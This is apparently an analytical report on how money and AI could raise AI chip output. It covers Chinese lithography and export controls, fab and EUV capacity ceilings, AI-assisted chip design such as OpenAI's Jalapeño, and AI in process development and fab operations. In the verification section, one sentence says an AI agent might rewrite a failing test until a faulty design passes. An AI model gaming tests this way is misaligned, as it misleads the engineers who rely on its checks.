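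Replacing the foreign machines is taking longer. Dylan Patel is confident that China will be able to make DUV machines entirely by itself by 2030, though in some cases it still buys parts such as lenses and stages from Japan. He guesses that China could then make about 100 a year, but calls this estimate "a shot in the dark". ASML already makes hundreds a year.

Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to produce many. ASML had EUV working to some extent in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. If China's prototype is now about as far along as ASML's machines were then, China would reach mass production between late 2031 and 2033 at a similar pace.

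#### Export controls and the limits of money

US export controls caused China's HBM shortage, but the difficulty of making HBM has prolonged it. Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM in 2024, until the controls cut them off. In 2025 Dean and Dwarkesh Patel cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that China would ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because it could not make enough HBM itself. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have kept buying from South Korea. Chinese factories could not replace those imports within a year or two because the manufacturing process is difficult, and money does not remove that difficulty.

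Likewise, China needs its own EUV machines because of export controls, but developing them would take years in any country. The controls may even have helped in one way, because Chinese fabs that cannot buy the best foreign tools have to buy Chinese ones, which gives local toolmakers guaranteed demand that Western suppliers lack.

China is therefore a poor guide to how fast a rich buyer could expand TSMC, because TSMC can order from ASML. China's experience does suggest that creating a second ASML would take well over a decade from the first serious effort, even with state funding and guaranteed customers.

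### What money could add over ten years

The next table assumes that a buyer with unlimited money starts in December 2026. The gains are in addition to the growth companies already plan. Figures in the second column come from companies, analysts or researchers, and those in the third are inferences.

| Time from December 2026 | Reported figures | Inferred gain in yearly output of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
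| 6 months | TSMC could offer Google only 5–10% more for 2026; a quarter of phones' 3 nm wafers would make about 2 gigawatts of AI chips | Up to 10%, mostly by outbidding other buyers |
| 2 years | Upgrading a fab takes about 2 years; packaging tools take at least 7–9 months to arrive; AI should already use 86% of 3 nm wafers in 2027 | 20–40%, from other buyers' wafers and memory, faster EUV machines and fuller cleanrooms |
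| 5 years | A new fab takes 4–5 years; ASML's plans imply about 110 EUV machines in 2028 | About 70%, if ASML and its suppliers keep expanding |
| 10 years | EUV took about 12 years to go from test chips to mass production | Three to four times as much, or more if a new technology succeeds |

The gain after six months is small because a new order takes about half a year to become finished chips. The two-year estimate starts from the 14% of 3 nm wafers that AI does not yet use. Buying all of them would raise AI's supply of 3 nm wafers by 16%. TSMC also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, which gives AI companies more wafers to bid for. The 40% estimate is optimistic because they would also need enough memory and packaging for all these chips.

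EUV machines set the limit for the later dates. Under ASML's plans, and with output steady at 110 machines a year after 2028, there would be about 810 machines at the end of 2030. If AI gets half of their time, Patel's figures give a ceiling of about 120 gigawatts of AI chips in 2031. If money kept ASML's output growing by 30% a year and let AI companies buy three-quarters of the machines' time, the ceiling would rise by about 70%, to about 200 gigawatts.

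Under the same assumptions, the ceiling in 2036 would be almost 700 gigawatts instead of 200. This is the most speculative number in the table, because Zeiss would have to expand its group of mirror specialists by about 30% a year for almost a decade, unless each specialist made more mirrors.

More fabs would also be needed. Making 200 gigawatts of chips a year takes about 11 million 3 nm wafers, the output of 46 fabs that each make 20,000 wafers a month. At $25 billion to $35 billion each, these fabs would cost $1.1 trillion to $1.6 trillion. The chips would also need 34 million memory wafers a year. The buyer could pay for all this but might not find enough tools and experienced engineers within five years.

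#### An earlier projection to 2030

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 enough chips would exist to devote the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s to a single training run, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. It expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Most of this growth would not depend on new fabs, because it expected leading-edge wafer output to grow by only 5% to 20% a year.

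TSMC's packaging capacity has since grown faster than the company planned in 2024, when it aimed for growth of 60% a year through 2026. Capacity was 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024, so that rate would give 84,000 to 90,000 at the end of 2026. Current estimates are about 55% higher, at 130,000 to 140,000. Strong demand brought extra supply within two years because packaging lines are fairly quick to build.

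Epoch AI's assumptions about wafers were less accurate. It assumed that data centre GPUs would take about 20% of leading-edge output, and its main case excluded the possibility that they would dominate TSMC's newest nodes. AI chips of all kinds are now on course to use most of the 3 nm supply. This makes higher chip output in 2030 more likely than Epoch AI assumed, but AI companies have also already used up much of the easy growth.

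Epoch AI also expected electricity to become the limit before chips. Patel now expects chips to become the limit first, because companies can generate power in many ways, including ship engines and fuel cells, while only ASML makes EUV machines.

According to more recent forecasts, the largest training runs could still use about 125 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025 without reaching hard limits on chips, energy or data. That is growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Chip production does not have to grow as fast, because an AI company can train for longer and devote more of its chips to a single run. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that shifting chips to training could sustain fivefold yearly growth in the computing used in training runs for another one or two years.

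## AI in chip design

Even unlimited money would probably raise the output of AI chips by only 20% to 40% within two years. A better chip design can increase total computing power by more than that without any extra wafers. If a new chip does twice as much useful work per wafer as the old one, switching to it has the same effect as doubling the number of fabs that make it. AI labour should also help more with design than with most of chipmaking, because engineers do nearly all design work on computers until tape-out.

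### The stages of a design

A high-performance chip on an advanced node usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years.

Architects first decide how many arithmetic units the chip needs, how much memory it should hold and how data should move. Engineers then write RTL, the logic code that describes what the circuit does at each clock tick. Other engineers verify the code by simulating it and by proving some of its properties mathematically. Layout tools turn the code into transistors and wires, and engineers adjust the result until every signal arrives in time. After tape-out, the fab makes a small first batch, called first silicon. If engineers find a serious fault, they correct the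 design and tape out again.

Companies rarely publish how much time, staff and money each stage takes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) assumes the split below for a custom chip, and the speed-ups that better tools might bring by about 2031. All the numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

| Stage | Mostly waits for | Assumed share of time | Assumed speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and logic code | Thinking | 15% | 4 times |
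| Verification | Thinking and computation | 35% | 2 times |
| Physical layout and checks | Computation | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Masks, wafers and assembly | The fab | 20% | 1.03 times |
| Testing first silicon | Finished chips | 10% | 1.2 times |

With a small allowance for extra checking, the whole project goes about 1.5 times as fast. If AI did the first three stages instantly, the project would go about three times as fast. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) predicts that autonomous design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people involved. Both estimates could be right if the larger one covers only the work before tape-out.

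### What AI does before tape-out

#### Architecture and logic code

AI agents can already design a small processor on their own. *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (Kundu) reports that the start-up Verkor gave its system a 219-word specification and had the finished layout of a simple CPU 12 hours later. In simulation, the CPU was about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. This version of the system reasoned poorly about architecture and timing, and it needed very precise instructions. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a later version that took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models.

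In August 2026 another start-up, Architect Labs, announced an accelerator called Redwood. Two human architects wrote the specification, and AI wrote and verified the logic in under two weeks. So far Redwood has run AI models only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The company expects it to do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that this figure is a projection for a Samsung process, and that nobody has yet made the chip on that process.

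People still choose the architecture of most chips, but this is starting to change. AI agents chose the architecture of a CPU called Frostbite, which did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor core in simulations of a 7 nm design. The ratio fell to 3.83 on the 15 test programs without AI tuning, according to Downing (2026) in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. The simple core was fairly easy to beat because it used an "in-order" design, which carries out instructions strictly in sequence.

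Agents seem to do better when they don't write all the logic code themselves. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) tested commercial agents with high-level synthesis, in which a tool translates an ordinary-looking program into logic code. The most promising method was for the tool to produce a first version and the agent to refine it. One likely reason is that AI models are trained on far more software than logic code.

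#### Verification

Toolmakers report their largest speed-ups in verification. Synopsys says its agents can produce checked logic code up to 50 times as fast in one workflow, and Cadence describes a checking task that went from five weeks to under a day. Wang warns that these results cover selected tasks with different starting points, so adding or multiplying them would not give the saving for a whole chip.

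Faster checking is also less useful if the AI that checks the design misunderstands it in the same way as the AI that wrote it. Wang gives the example of a buffer that passes data between two circuits. A careless attempt to speed up the buffer can make it take in data just as the receiver stops accepting it, so the data is lost. A test in which the receiver is always ready will miss the fault. An agent might also rewrite a failing test until the faulty design passes, so Wang wants engineers to keep the final tests out of its reach.

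Chip design has a lot of room for improvement. In a 2024 survey sponsored by a toolmaker, only 14% of custom-chip projects had first silicon that worked, and 75% were behind schedule.

#### Physical layout

Cadence and Synopsys have sold AI layout tools since the early 2020s, and customers had used them to complete hundreds of designs by 2024. These tools search many possible layouts, while an engineer sets the goals and decides what to try next. Newer AI agents can run several tools in turn and respond to the results. Cadence has separate agents for logic, layout, analogue circuits, and boards and packaging, according to *The autonomous chip to system engineer has arrived* (Cadence, 2026). Synopsys planned to release its Autopilot platform, with seven specialised agents, by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing,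 2026).

Nvidia has published one of the few figures for how much staff time AI saves in chip design. Each new process node needs a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits from which engineers build larger ones. Adapting the library used to take eight engineers about ten months, and one GPU can now do it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. This saves more than six person-years of work, but only once per node. Another Nvidia system designed an adder that takes up 25% less area than one designed with standard tools, *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says the company is still "a long way" from designing chips without people.

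#### The AlphaChip dispute

An earlier layout system, Google's AlphaChip, caused a long argument. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Critics inside and outside Google disputed this and complained that Google had not released enough data and code for a fair test. A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older algorithms and commercial software usually did better. Google replied that the team had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and used too little computing power.

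*Nature* reviewed the paper and in 2024 let it stand with an addendum. That year Google DeepMind said Google had used AlphaChip for three generations of its TPU. According to Tom's Hardware, it has published little detail since. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip suggests that it works well enough for Google, but not that it beats the best commercial tools. Whether it does also matters less now that agents can do much more than arrange blocks.

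### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is better evidence than the start-ups' designs because it has been fabricated. OpenAI designed this accelerator with Broadcom to run AI models. OpenAI (2026) says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance custom chip.

The nine months exclude the earliest work. *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) counts them from the first logic code and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out, which is fast for a new team but only slightly less than the usual 18 to 24 months.

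AI's best-documented contribution was to improve arithmetic circuits that engineers had already optimised. It improved one multiplier by 56% and made the matrix units 10% smaller and the vector units 8% smaller. Even if these units filled half the die, shrinking them would free only about 5% of its area. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this work took weeks off the schedule.

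AI also helped with verification. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, described hundreds of agents working overnight on verification, timing and area. Broadcom could also reuse circuits from earlier chips, which probably saved time without any AI. AI may have saved a few months in total, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that would show whether it did.

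| Date | Progress on Jalapeño |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First logic code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First chips run in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the fab |
| 2027 | Production increases, with most of the output late in the year |

The project takes about 41 months, from the first hires to the end of 2027. If AI had written, checked and laid out the chip in a single day, most of the chips could have arrived at most nine months sooner, shortening the project by about a fifth.

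### How much more computing a wafer can give

OpenAI compares chips by the work they do per watt, because electricity limits its data centres. When factories limit the supply of chips, work per die and per gigabyte of memory matter more. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) contains enough data to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB300 on both measures for two large models. The GB300 package has two large compute dies, 288 GB of HBM and a power rating of 1,400 watts. Jalapeño has one large compute die, 216 GB of HBM and a power rating of 700 watts.

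| Jalapeño's output relative to GB300 | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Per watt | 1.67 times | 1.53 times |
| Per compute die | 1.67 times | 1.53 times |
| Per gigabyte of HBM | 1.11 times | 1.02 times |

Jalapeño does much more work per logic die than the GB300, but hardly any more per gigabyte of memory. As long as HBM is the binding constraint, making Jalapeños instead of GB300s would add little to the world's computing power.

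Some of the gain per die also comes from manufacturing, since Jalapeño uses the 3 nm node and GB300 the 5 nm family. Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison because it also uses 3 nm. Jalapeño's revised version can do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second per die, 23% fewer than Rubin's 17.5 quadrillion. Shan and colleagues still found that Jalapeño did more work per megawatt. They watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests used short, simple requests.

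#### Number formats

The chip designer Reiner Pope explains in Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up* that the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits it handles. Going from 8 bits to 4 should therefore make room for four times as many multipliers, though the speed gain on Nvidia's B300 is threefold. Going from 4 bits to 2 could speed up arithmetic by a similar amount. But a chip limited by memory speed would become at most twice as fast, because each number would take half as long to fetch. Models also lose accuracy with so few bits, so the gain still available from using fewer bits is probably between nothing and a factor of two.

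#### Specialisation

Google has split its latest TPU into one chip for training and another for running models, as Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The chip for running models has 20% less peak arithmetic than the training chip, three times as much on-chip memory and 32% more memory bandwidth, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026). It should therefore be about 1.3 times as fast on work limited by memory bandwidth. Designers could perhaps reach 1.5 times with chips built for a narrower range of work.

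Chips can also save work by skipping zeros. Dally warns in Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* that doing much more of this would break up the regular patterns that make GPUs efficient and require extra circuits to handle the irregularity.

#### Memory use

OpenAI calculated that Jalapeño could generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user if memory bandwidth were the only limit. In tests with DeepSeek and Kimi, Jalapeño reached about 700. The comparison is rough because the calculation and the tests may involve models of different sizes, but it suggests that designers could make the chip 1.5 to 2 times as fast by keeping data closer to the arithmetic units and reducing delays.

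Multiplying the three ranges gives

$$(1\text{ to }2)\times(1.3\text{ to }1.5)\times(1.5\text{ to }2)\approx 2\text{ to }6$$

This is a guess at how much chip designs could still improve on today's nodes, and the true figure may be lower because the three gains overlap. At the 1.35-fold yearly improvement that Dean expected for AI chips, a two- to sixfold gain would take two to six years, though AI labour could shorten that time.

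Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold before it nears physical limits. Those figures include gains from better manufacturing, so most of the improvement would probably come from new processes and new kinds of memory.

### After tape-out

A finished design first needs masks. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have made some of the calculations for mask patterns 40 to 60 times as fast, but machines still have to make about 70 physical plates for a 3 nm chip. The wafers then take months to process. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association put this at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Shan and colleagues report that engineers had worked with Jalapeño's silicon for only about three months by August 2026, which implies that it arrived about six months after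 tape-out. The wait may have been shorter, because a model was running on the chip in early 2026 according to OpenAI's own timeline.

Engineers must next test the chip at different voltages and temperatures and with different software. Later, the factory must test every chip it makes. AI can help choose the tests. A study by the chipmaker NXP suggested dropping 42% to 74% of the tests for some products, Wang reports. The share of time saved could be much smaller if the remaining tests are the long ones, and dropping the wrong test would send faulty chips to customers.

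Software used to be a serious obstacle for new accelerators, because specialists had to write kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a particular chip. AI now does much of this work. OpenAI used it to get three models running well on Jalapeño in two months, though they were not in its original plans for the chip. For selected parts of one model, the AI's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Better kernels also let customers do more with the chips they already own, without waiting for a fab to make new ones.

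#### The cost of a late error

The worst errors are those that engineers find only in first silicon. If a chip has a probability $p$ of needing a correction, and the correction takes $D$ months, the average delay is $pD$. Suppose that every project in the survey whose first silicon failed needed six months for new masks, wafers and packages:

$$0.86 \times 6 \approx 5.2 \text{ months}$$

If better verification halved the failure rate, the average project would save 2.6 months, as much as cutting a nine-month design to about six and a half months. Some faults need only a software change, which would reduce the saving, but some chips need several corrections, which would increase it.

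A new set of masks probably costs tens of millions of dollars, but the delay can cost far more. At the rents Patel gives, delaying a gigawatt of chips by six months could postpone $5 billion to $6.5 billion of income. A company that can use the wafers for its previous chip instead would lose much less.

Even a good chip design may have to wait for production. Faster design would not have helped Tesla's AI5 chip, which is late largely because its design partner gave scarce TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google, according to TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML*.

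### Terafab's plan for a cycle of weeks

Terafab is meant to cut the chip design cycle from 6–9 months to a few weeks by making masks, processing wafers, packaging and testing on one site, according to 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*, which cites The Information. These steps all come after tape-out, so the 6–9 months probably run from a finished layout to a tested chip. Jalapeño's wait of up to six months is consistent with this.

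Musk has described a related goal of making and testing about ten designs a year at the research fab near Austin. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Wants Tesla, SpaceX To Test 10 Chip Designs A Year* reports that he did not mean ten products in mass production, and that he considers two years from the start of a major design to volume production fast. Ten designs a year means starting a new one about every five weeks, but each can take longer than that to finish. If a design took 20 weeks to make and test, the fab would need about four in progress at once, but engineers would have to start the next few designs before they had learned from the first.

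A single site saves shipping time and lets the mask makers start at once, but it does not remove any process steps. An advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to go through about 70 printing steps, or 1.4 to 2 days per step, including time spent waiting for a free tool. If the research fab kept enough spare tools to halve that time (the halving is an invented figure), wafers would take 7 to 10 weeks. With masks, packaging and testing, the full cycle would take about three months.

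That would be a large improvement, and money could buy it, because the research fab does not need to keep its tools busy. The fab should cost about $3 billion and make perhaps a few thousand wafers a month, according to Newswav's *Elon Musk lays out Terafab AI chip project plan*. A production fab could also rush a few test wafers this way, but it would lose output if it kept tools free for every wafer.

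A cycle of a few weeks is plausible for simple test chips with few layers. It could also work for changes to the upper wiring, if the fab kept half-finished wafers ready. It looks infeasible for a complete accelerator on a 2 nm or 3 nm process, even if AI finishes each new design overnight. The time between Tesla's first test chip and a corrected second version will be the first real evidence of how short the cycle can be for a simple chip.

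## AI in process research and factory operation

A finished design is of little use until a fab has a process that can make it with few defects. Engineers develop that process by experiment and spend most of the time waiting for wafers. Faster analysis alone therefore saves little time, so the main question is how far AI could reduce the number of experiments.

### The cycle of experiments

A modern process has more than a thousand steps, each with its own recipe of tool settings. Engineers run a batch of test wafers, measure them, look for the causes of defects and change some settings. They repeat this until enough of the dies work.

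Even rare faults add up over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one die in 2,000 (an invented figure), only 61% of the dies would survive.

The cause of a defect can also lie hundreds of steps earlier. A slightly uneven film from step 50, for example, may do no harm until an etching tool cuts through the thin part at step 350.

Other faults are so rare that they appear only in large production runs. If one wafer in 500 has a fault, a test batch of 25 has a 5% chance of including it, while a run of 1,000 has an 86% chance. AI might guess from earlier processes that such a fault could occur, but engineers would still have to run many wafers to find out.

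#### A worked example

Suppose that test wafers take 12 weeks to pass through the fab, analysis takes 2 weeks and a process needs six rounds (all invented figures). The total time is

$$T = R\,(w + a) = 6 \times (12 + 2) = 84 \text{ weeks}$$

where $R$ is the number of rounds, $w$ the weeks that wafers spend in the fab and $a$ the weeks of analysis.

| Change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
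|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 | 84 |
| Instant analysis | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| Half as many rounds | 3 | 14 | 42 |
| Both | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Both, with a partial run in place of one full run | 3 | 12, 12 and 3 | 27 |

Instant analysis saves only 12 weeks. Halving the number of rounds as well saves another 36.

The last row is based on a partial run, in which wafers go through only the steps that engineers want to study. This can take days or weeks instead of months. A partial run works well for checking things like whether a film is thick enough, but it cannot reveal a defect that would appear 300 steps later.

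Engineers can also test many settings at once. Eight batches with different settings take the same 12 weeks as one, if the fab has room for them. At $20,000 a wafer, eight batches of 25 would displace $4 million of production. A fab that sells 20,000 wafers a month at that price earns about $90 million a week, so reaching full production even one week sooner would easily pay for them. But engineers have to choose all eight settings before they see any results. AI would help them choose a useful set and compare the results.

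### Engineers against algorithms

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which engineers and algorithms competed to develop the same etching process at the lowest cost. The team, from the toolmaker Lam Research, used a simulated tool because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair contest.

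The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings, and the simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements. A recipe succeeded if all six measurements met their targets, and a random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for use of the tool.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the three juniors to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

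The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Three versions made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 beat the best engineer. The researchers let one of the other 287 attempts continue past that limit, and it reached the target at $739,000. The algorithms had no built-in information about plasma or etching, so they wasted many trials on settings an engineer would have ruled out.

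The algorithms did much better when the best engineer ran the early trials and narrowed the range of each setting before handing over. With the best algorithm, the median cost fell to $52,000, half of what the engineer had spent working alone. If the handover came too early, the algorithm had too little information, and if it came too late, the engineer had already spent a lot on fine-tuning, where people made slow progress and the algorithms were better.

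This combination saved more money than time. The engineers tried about four recipes per batch, so $105,000 paid for about 21 batches. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, so the combined method probably needed almost as many batches as the engineer alone. A buyer with unlimited money would care more about the number of batches than about cost, and would want software that chooses many good recipes for each batch.

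### AI agents as process engineers

Language models start with much of the knowledge that the 2023 algorithms lacked. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on two 2025 OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, on a simulated tool for atomic layer deposition. Atomic layer deposition grows a film one very thin layer at a time by exposing the surface to two gases in turn. With no earlier data on the process, the agents had to find how long each exposure should last.

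The agents usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human experts. Without a starting guess, they needed an average of 21 experiments for one process, but a single hint about the gas or the likely exposure time cut this to about 14. Their answers varied a good deal from run to run. In another test, the film kept growing for as long as the gas flowed, which should not happen in this method. The agents noticed this in only three to six runs out of ten, mostly those in which they had tried long exposures.

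An agent has since done similar work on a real machine. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude to write recipes for a mirror similar to those in EUV machines, made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be within 3% of 6.85 nm thick.

The first mirror missed the target by 20%. After one round of measurements and corrections the error was 2.26%, and after a second it was 0.79%. People made all the measurements, and the agent had no way to change them. These results are good evidence that an AI agent can learn quickly from real experiments. They do not show that the agent was faster than a person, because the researchers planned to make a comparison mirror from a new recipe written by a person but did not make it. The researchers also had to amend the agent's instructions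 seven times.

The researchers found 16 ways the link between agent and machine could fail. In one case, the control software accepted a command to switch on a power supply and then discarded it without warning. A fab would have to fix problems like this on many types of tools before it let agents run experiments on them.

*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger saving, with an etching recipe found in five trials, compared with 84 for the best engineer in the 2023 game. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 84 comes from the earlier study, which used a different simulator, and the five exclude the data used beforehand to train a software imitation of the tool. The resulting hole was also only 6 nm deeper than the minimum of 2,250 nm, so a small drift in a real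 machine could have left it too shallow.

All these experiments covered a single step or a simple sequence. An AI system can propose thousands of recipes for each, but someone still has to test them, so the useful skill is choosing the few experiments that will reveal the most. Wang describes the same problem in chip design, where agents can produce more variants than engineers and checking tools can examine.

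### Simulation in place of wafers

Simulation can replace some experiments. The simulator in the etching game took under ten minutes per recipe, so it could test all 84 of the best engineer's recipes in under 14 hours. But the Lam researchers had calibrated it with real data, and only closely enough to follow the same general trends. They expected engineers would always need new data close to the target, where small interactions between settings matter most.

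In the mirror experiment, the researchers used deposition rates from earlier mirrors to calculate that the task's settings would give a thickness within 0.5% of earlier measurements. The first real mirror was off by 20%, evidently because the old rates no longer matched the machine. Making two real mirrors allowed the researchers to correct the error, which further analysis of the old data would probably not have revealed.

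Simulation works better for printing patterns, because engineers understand how light behaves. Light spreads at the edges of a mask, so the printed shapes differ from the drawn ones. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask pattern, a method called optical proximity correction. General settings handle most of the layout, but engineers may add thousands of lines of special rules for patterns that still print badly. A new rule that fixes one spot can make another print worse.

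*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on this work. The agent proposed a change, ran it through commercial simulation software and wrote down what it had learned before the next attempt. It had ten attempts on each of 20 small layouts. The table shows the largest printing error in each layout, averaged across the layouts.

| Layer | Before | Bayesian optimisation | AI agent |
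|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor gates | 18.3 nm | 17.9 nm | 5.4 nm |
| First layer of wiring | 22.1 nm | 21.8 nm | 15.7 nm |

The agent made far better use of the same ten attempts than the optimiser did, partly because it could write new rules while the optimiser could only tune existing settings. The agent used a fairly small open-weight model, so a stronger one might do better. However, the layouts came from a free 45 nm design kit, and masks for a 3 nm process already have far more elaborate corrections. Better corrections could reduce the number of test masks and wafers needed, but the study did not print any.

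### AI in the daily running of a fab

NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that TSMC was using NVIDIA processors and software in several parts of its fabs. IT-Online's *TSMC uses Nvidia for design and manufacture* (2026) gives figures for two of these uses. The toolmaker Applied Materials has published a similar claim about its own simulation software.

| Use | Gain claimed by the companies |
|---|---|
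| Calculating mask patterns at TSMC | 20–50% better cost-effectiveness or turnaround time |
| Simulating chemistry for new materials at TSMC | 50 times as fast, on average |
| Simulating how a process step shapes the wafer surface (Applied Materials) | Up to 35 times as fast |
| Process control, scheduling and defect detection at TSMC | Improvements, with no figures |

None of these figures measures yield or the number of wafers a fab makes. The gain claimed for mask calculations is also much smaller than the 40- to 60-fold speed-ups that Nvidia and its partners have reported for some of the same calculations. Applied Materials says its software cuts week-long studies to a single day. In the worked example, this would take at most a week off a 14-week round, unless the faster simulations let engineers skip a round.

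#### Finding defects and their causes

Inspection machines photograph wafers, and software separates defects from harmless marks. Once engineers know the type of defect, they look for the tool that caused it. *SemiFA* (2026) describes an AI agent that can do this by retrieving the five most similar defects from a database, adding recent alarms and sensor readings from the suspected tool, and ranking the possible causes. For example, if the defects formed a ring and the plasma power had drifted, the agent could suggest that the plasma was etching unevenly.

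The memory maker Micron uses AI to recognise known defects and detect new ones. In Business Standard's *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection*, a Micron manager said the AI made a "huge difference" compared with the older system, but gave no number. He also said about 80% of the data behind such models came from inside the company. An outside AI company therefore could not easily build them without a chipmaker's help.

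Even chipmakers can have little data on a particular problem. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) tries to use sensor readings taken during etching to predict the etch depth across a wafer. Its dataset had fewer than 100 wafers, and the condition of the etching chamber drifted from one wafer to the next. If such predictions become reliable, engineers will be able to estimate the etch depth on every wafer without stopping to measure it.

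Fabs have good reason to be careful about letting AI change settings on its own. Yanguas-Gil (2026) warns in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* that contamination or low yield can spread through several steps before anyone detects it. In a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, a bad setting that goes unnoticed for three days affects about 2,000 wafers, worth some $40 million when finished. Fabs will therefore probably let AI recommend changes at first, and later let it make small ones within fixed limits.

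#### Scheduling and maintenance

A 3 nm wafer returns to lithography machines about 70 times, so thousands of wafers at different stages compete for the same tools. Scheduling software decides which goes next. A standard approximation from queueing theory shows how much this can matter:

$$W \approx V \times \frac{u}{1-u} \times t$$

Here $W$ is the average wait at a tool, $t$ the average processing time, $u$ the share of available time the tool is busy, and $V$ a measure of how irregularly wafers arrive and how much processing times vary. When a tool is busy 90% of the time, the middle term is 9. At 95% it is 19, so waits more than double.

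Suppose AI scheduling halved $V$. The fab could halve the waits at the same output, or keep the waits the same and raise use from 90% to about 95%, which gives 5% more output. Shorter waits would also speed up experiments. If test wafers spent half of their 12 weeks in queues, halving the waits would shorten each round by three weeks.

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to spot worn parts before they fail, so that technicians can replace them at a convenient time. Public measurements of its effect in leading-edge fabs are scarce, but it can add no more capacity than the machines now lose to downtime. Patel assumes that EUV machines run 90% of the time. Raising that to 93% would add about 3% to their capacity, and eliminating all stoppages would add 11%. Technicians still have to clean the machines and change parts, so a gain of a few per cent is more plausible.

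### How much more existing fabs could make

Fabs can increase output without new machines by processing more wafers or by getting more working dies from each one. The second has more potential. A simple model of yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The table applies it to a large AI die of 8 square centimetres. The defect rates are invented.

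| Process | Defects per cm² | Yield | Yield with half the defects | Gain in working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.08 | 53% | 73% | 38% |
| Mature | 0.03 | 79% | 89% | 13% |

Halving the defects adds about three times as much output on the new process as on the older one. Designers can reduce the loss from defects by switching off faulty parts of a die and selling the rest, so the gains would be smaller in both cases.

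TSMC's engineers have worked on the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes for years, and analysts expected its 3 nm lines to run above their rated capacity in late 2026. If AI halved both the remaining defects and the irregularity in scheduling, a mature fab could make almost 20% more working dies. Halving both is optimistic, because people have already fixed the easier problems. A gain of 5% to 10% seems more realistic.

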